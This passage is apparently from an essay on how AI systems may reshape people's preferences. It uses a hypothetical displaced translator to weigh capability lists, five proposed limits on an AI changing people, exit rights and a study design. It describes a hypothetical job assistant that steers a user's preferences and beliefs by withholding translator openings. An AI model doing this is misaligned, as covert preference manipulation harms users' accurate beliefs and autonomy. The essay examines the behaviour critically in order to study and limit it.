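H(S) is the uncertainty about what will happen, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what Ana did. If she can choose among four actions that reliably lead to four different jobs, she can have up to log₂4 = 2 bits of control. If applying for translation work now leads only to checking, three outcomes remain and the maximum falls to log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. But if a company invents a new kind of checking job, the maximum returns to 2 bits. The formula doesn't distinguish a translation career from a second kind of checking unless someone specifies which outcomes count as different and how much each matters.

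Capability lists include such judgements from the start. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) proposes a version in which evaluators would compare people's lives after an AI system is introduced with their lives under a credible alternative. They would report changes in health, finances, relationships, meaning and agency separately for each affected group. They would also set minimum levels, and no gain elsewhere could make up for pushing someone below one.

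The result depends heavily on the list. Ana's case would look serious if the list included practising a skilled profession, but would barely count if it included only having a decent job. Ruan accepts that no formula can determine the weights and floors, and wants researchers to publish how their conclusions change when these are varied. Publishing this makes the judgement easier to dispute, and a measure of options probably can't do more than that.

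### Five conditions on changing someone

*Constructive Alignment*, which Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran presented at a workshop in January 2026, proposes that an AI system serve people's estimated well-being only within five limits on how it changes them. These limits don't mention persuasion, so in principle they could apply to Ana's assistant.

The inner coherence condition limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. The system adds up this conflict over time, and the total must stay below a tolerance. But Ana's conflict is greatest while she works as a checker and still thinks of herself as a translator. Adaptation removes that conflict, so the condition may favour an assistant that lets her forget she was a translator.

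Reflective endorsement requires that a person's regret about the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she has at the end, stay within a limit. Ana would easily meet this condition, for the same reason as Alice.

Bounded influence is more promising. It measures the gap between Ana's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline, and limits both the sum of the gaps over time and the largest single gap. In the earlier model of her two jobs, the value she placed on translating fell from 10 to 6.5, 4.75 and 3.875 after the assistant stopped searching. If the baseline is an assistant that kept searching, the gaps are 0, 3.5, 5.25 and 6.125, which add up to 14.875. A limit of 3 on any single gap would detect the change in the second period. If the baseline is no assistant, and the commissions would have ended anyway, every gap is zero.

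Epistemic integrity means the system must not make a person's factual beliefs less accurate when those beliefs affect what she wants. Suppose one job opening in twenty is for a translator, and Ana knows this. If she comes to believe there are none because her assistant never shows her any, the assistant has broken this condition without saying anything false. This is probably the easiest of the five conditions to check, since researchers can count the openings.

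The last condition, empowerment under uncertainty, requires the system to protect a person's future options when its estimate of what she wants is uncertain. This could be a safeguard before the loss. But once Ana has chosen checking for years and rated it highly, the assistant's estimate may be very certain, and the protection will weaken when it would do the most good.

The paper presents the conditions as a starting point and leaves open the tolerances, the measures of distance and the choice of baseline. It also suggests that systems with more influence over people should meet stricter requirements.

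### Meaningful choice and exit

Ruan applies a broader standard to economies in which AI can do most intellectual work. Under this standard, people should have meaningful options, understand their consequences, be able to refuse or leave, remain able to change their aims, and have a say in running the systems that structure their choices. Ruan also treats some of these as minimum requirements, including consent, exit, appeal to a human, and freedom from manipulation.

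Ruan would evaluate an AI system together with the institutions around it. In an invented example, two firms install identical software that halves the labour needed for each unit of output. One dismisses workers quickly and gives most of the gain to shareholders. The other phases in the change, insures wages, shortens working hours and involves workers in redesigning their jobs. The two firms might score about equally on profit and productivity, but their workers would have very different options afterwards. Ruan therefore wants every large programme that replaces work to have a "Flourishing Transition Account", which would cover effects on income, skills, relationships and meaning, among other things.

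Such an account could include the translation software. It is less clear who would keep the account, because Ana freelanced for several publishers and none of them replaced a whole job. Exit would also need a careful definition, since her freedom to leave her checking work means little if she has no other work to go to.

People who are content may reasonably ask why an outsider should judge that their lives lack something. Ruan replies that satisfying existing preferences isn't neutral, because those preferences partly reflect who owns what and which choices institutions have allowed. Ruan thinks it is better to make value judgements openly, where people can contest them, than to leave them to whoever controls the system. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks doing nothing avoids paternalism, but it doesn't give anyone the right to overrule Ana.

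How paternalistic these methods are depends mostly on what people do with the results. If the assistant shows Ana an opening for a translator, she can ignore it. But if contented checkers would rather have higher wages, spending public money to keep literary translation going needs a justification other than what they want. One might be that it would give students who haven't yet chosen a career more options.

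### A study of translators

A study of Ana's profession could combine several of these methods. Researchers could recruit 600 literary translators through translators' associations, all working in languages where publishers have barely begun to use machine translation. Publishers in some languages would probably switch during the study and others wouldn't, so researchers could compare the markets without taking work away from anyone for an experiment.

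At the start, and every six months for five years, participants would say which job they would choose if both paid the same and had plenty of vacancies. They would also say what share of their hourly pay they would give up to translate instead of check, what they thought made work worthwhile, and how many openings they believed there were. A short test translation would track their skill. The researchers would record the commissions and fees actually available, and whether editors and translators' groups were still active. The researchers would need to keep following people who left the profession, since they might have changed most.

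Suppose participants would at first give up 20% of their pay to translate. After three years, the figure is 6% in languages where publishers have switched and 17% in the others. It has fallen by 14 points in the first group and 3 in the second, so the estimated effect of losing the work is 11 points. This assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. The estimate may be too low, because translators who still have work will have read about those who don't and may already be adapting.

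The researchers could separate the assistant's effect from the market's by giving everyone the same job-finding assistant and randomly varying what it suggests. Half would see only jobs that fit their records, while the rest would also see any current opening for a translator. If the second group kept more of their interest in translating, developers would have an easy way to limit the change.

In the fourth year, the study would randomly offer participants who had lost most of their commissions either a short book to translate, with an editor's help, or new checking work for the same fee. If half of the 600 had lost their work and a third of those had dropped out, 100 people would remain for each offer, about enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. At €5,000 each, the work would cost €1 million. The analysis would count everyone in their assigned group,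 even if they declined the offer, because otherwise the translating group would contain only people who still liked the idea of translating.

Finally, the researchers would show participants their own answers from the first year and ask whether they stood by their present view, and why. This would be less likely to push Ana toward a particular answer than a lecture on sour grapes, because she would be comparing her present view with what she herself had said earlier.

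| What the study finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| She already preferred checking before the work disappeared | The deadlines and pay had worn her down |
| She would still choose translating on equal terms but has stopped looking for it | Resignation, with her preference unchanged |
| Her interest fell after the loss and came back with the commission | Adaptation to the lack of work |
| Her interest fell after the loss and didn't come back | Learning, lasting adaptation, or the loss of skills and colleagues |

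The last row would be the hardest to interpret. The test translations would show whether the people in it had become worse at the work. Comparing their first-year answers with what they now remember would show whether they misremembered how much they had liked it. If someone had kept her skill, remembered her old enthusiasm accurately and could explain why she no longer felt it, there would be a strong case that she had changed her mind for good reasons.

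Ana's niece would need a different version of the test because she has no earlier answers to compare. The researchers could offer a first commission to randomly chosen language students and see how many wanted another. If many did, the students' previous lack of interest would have reflected what they had seen more than what they could enjoy.
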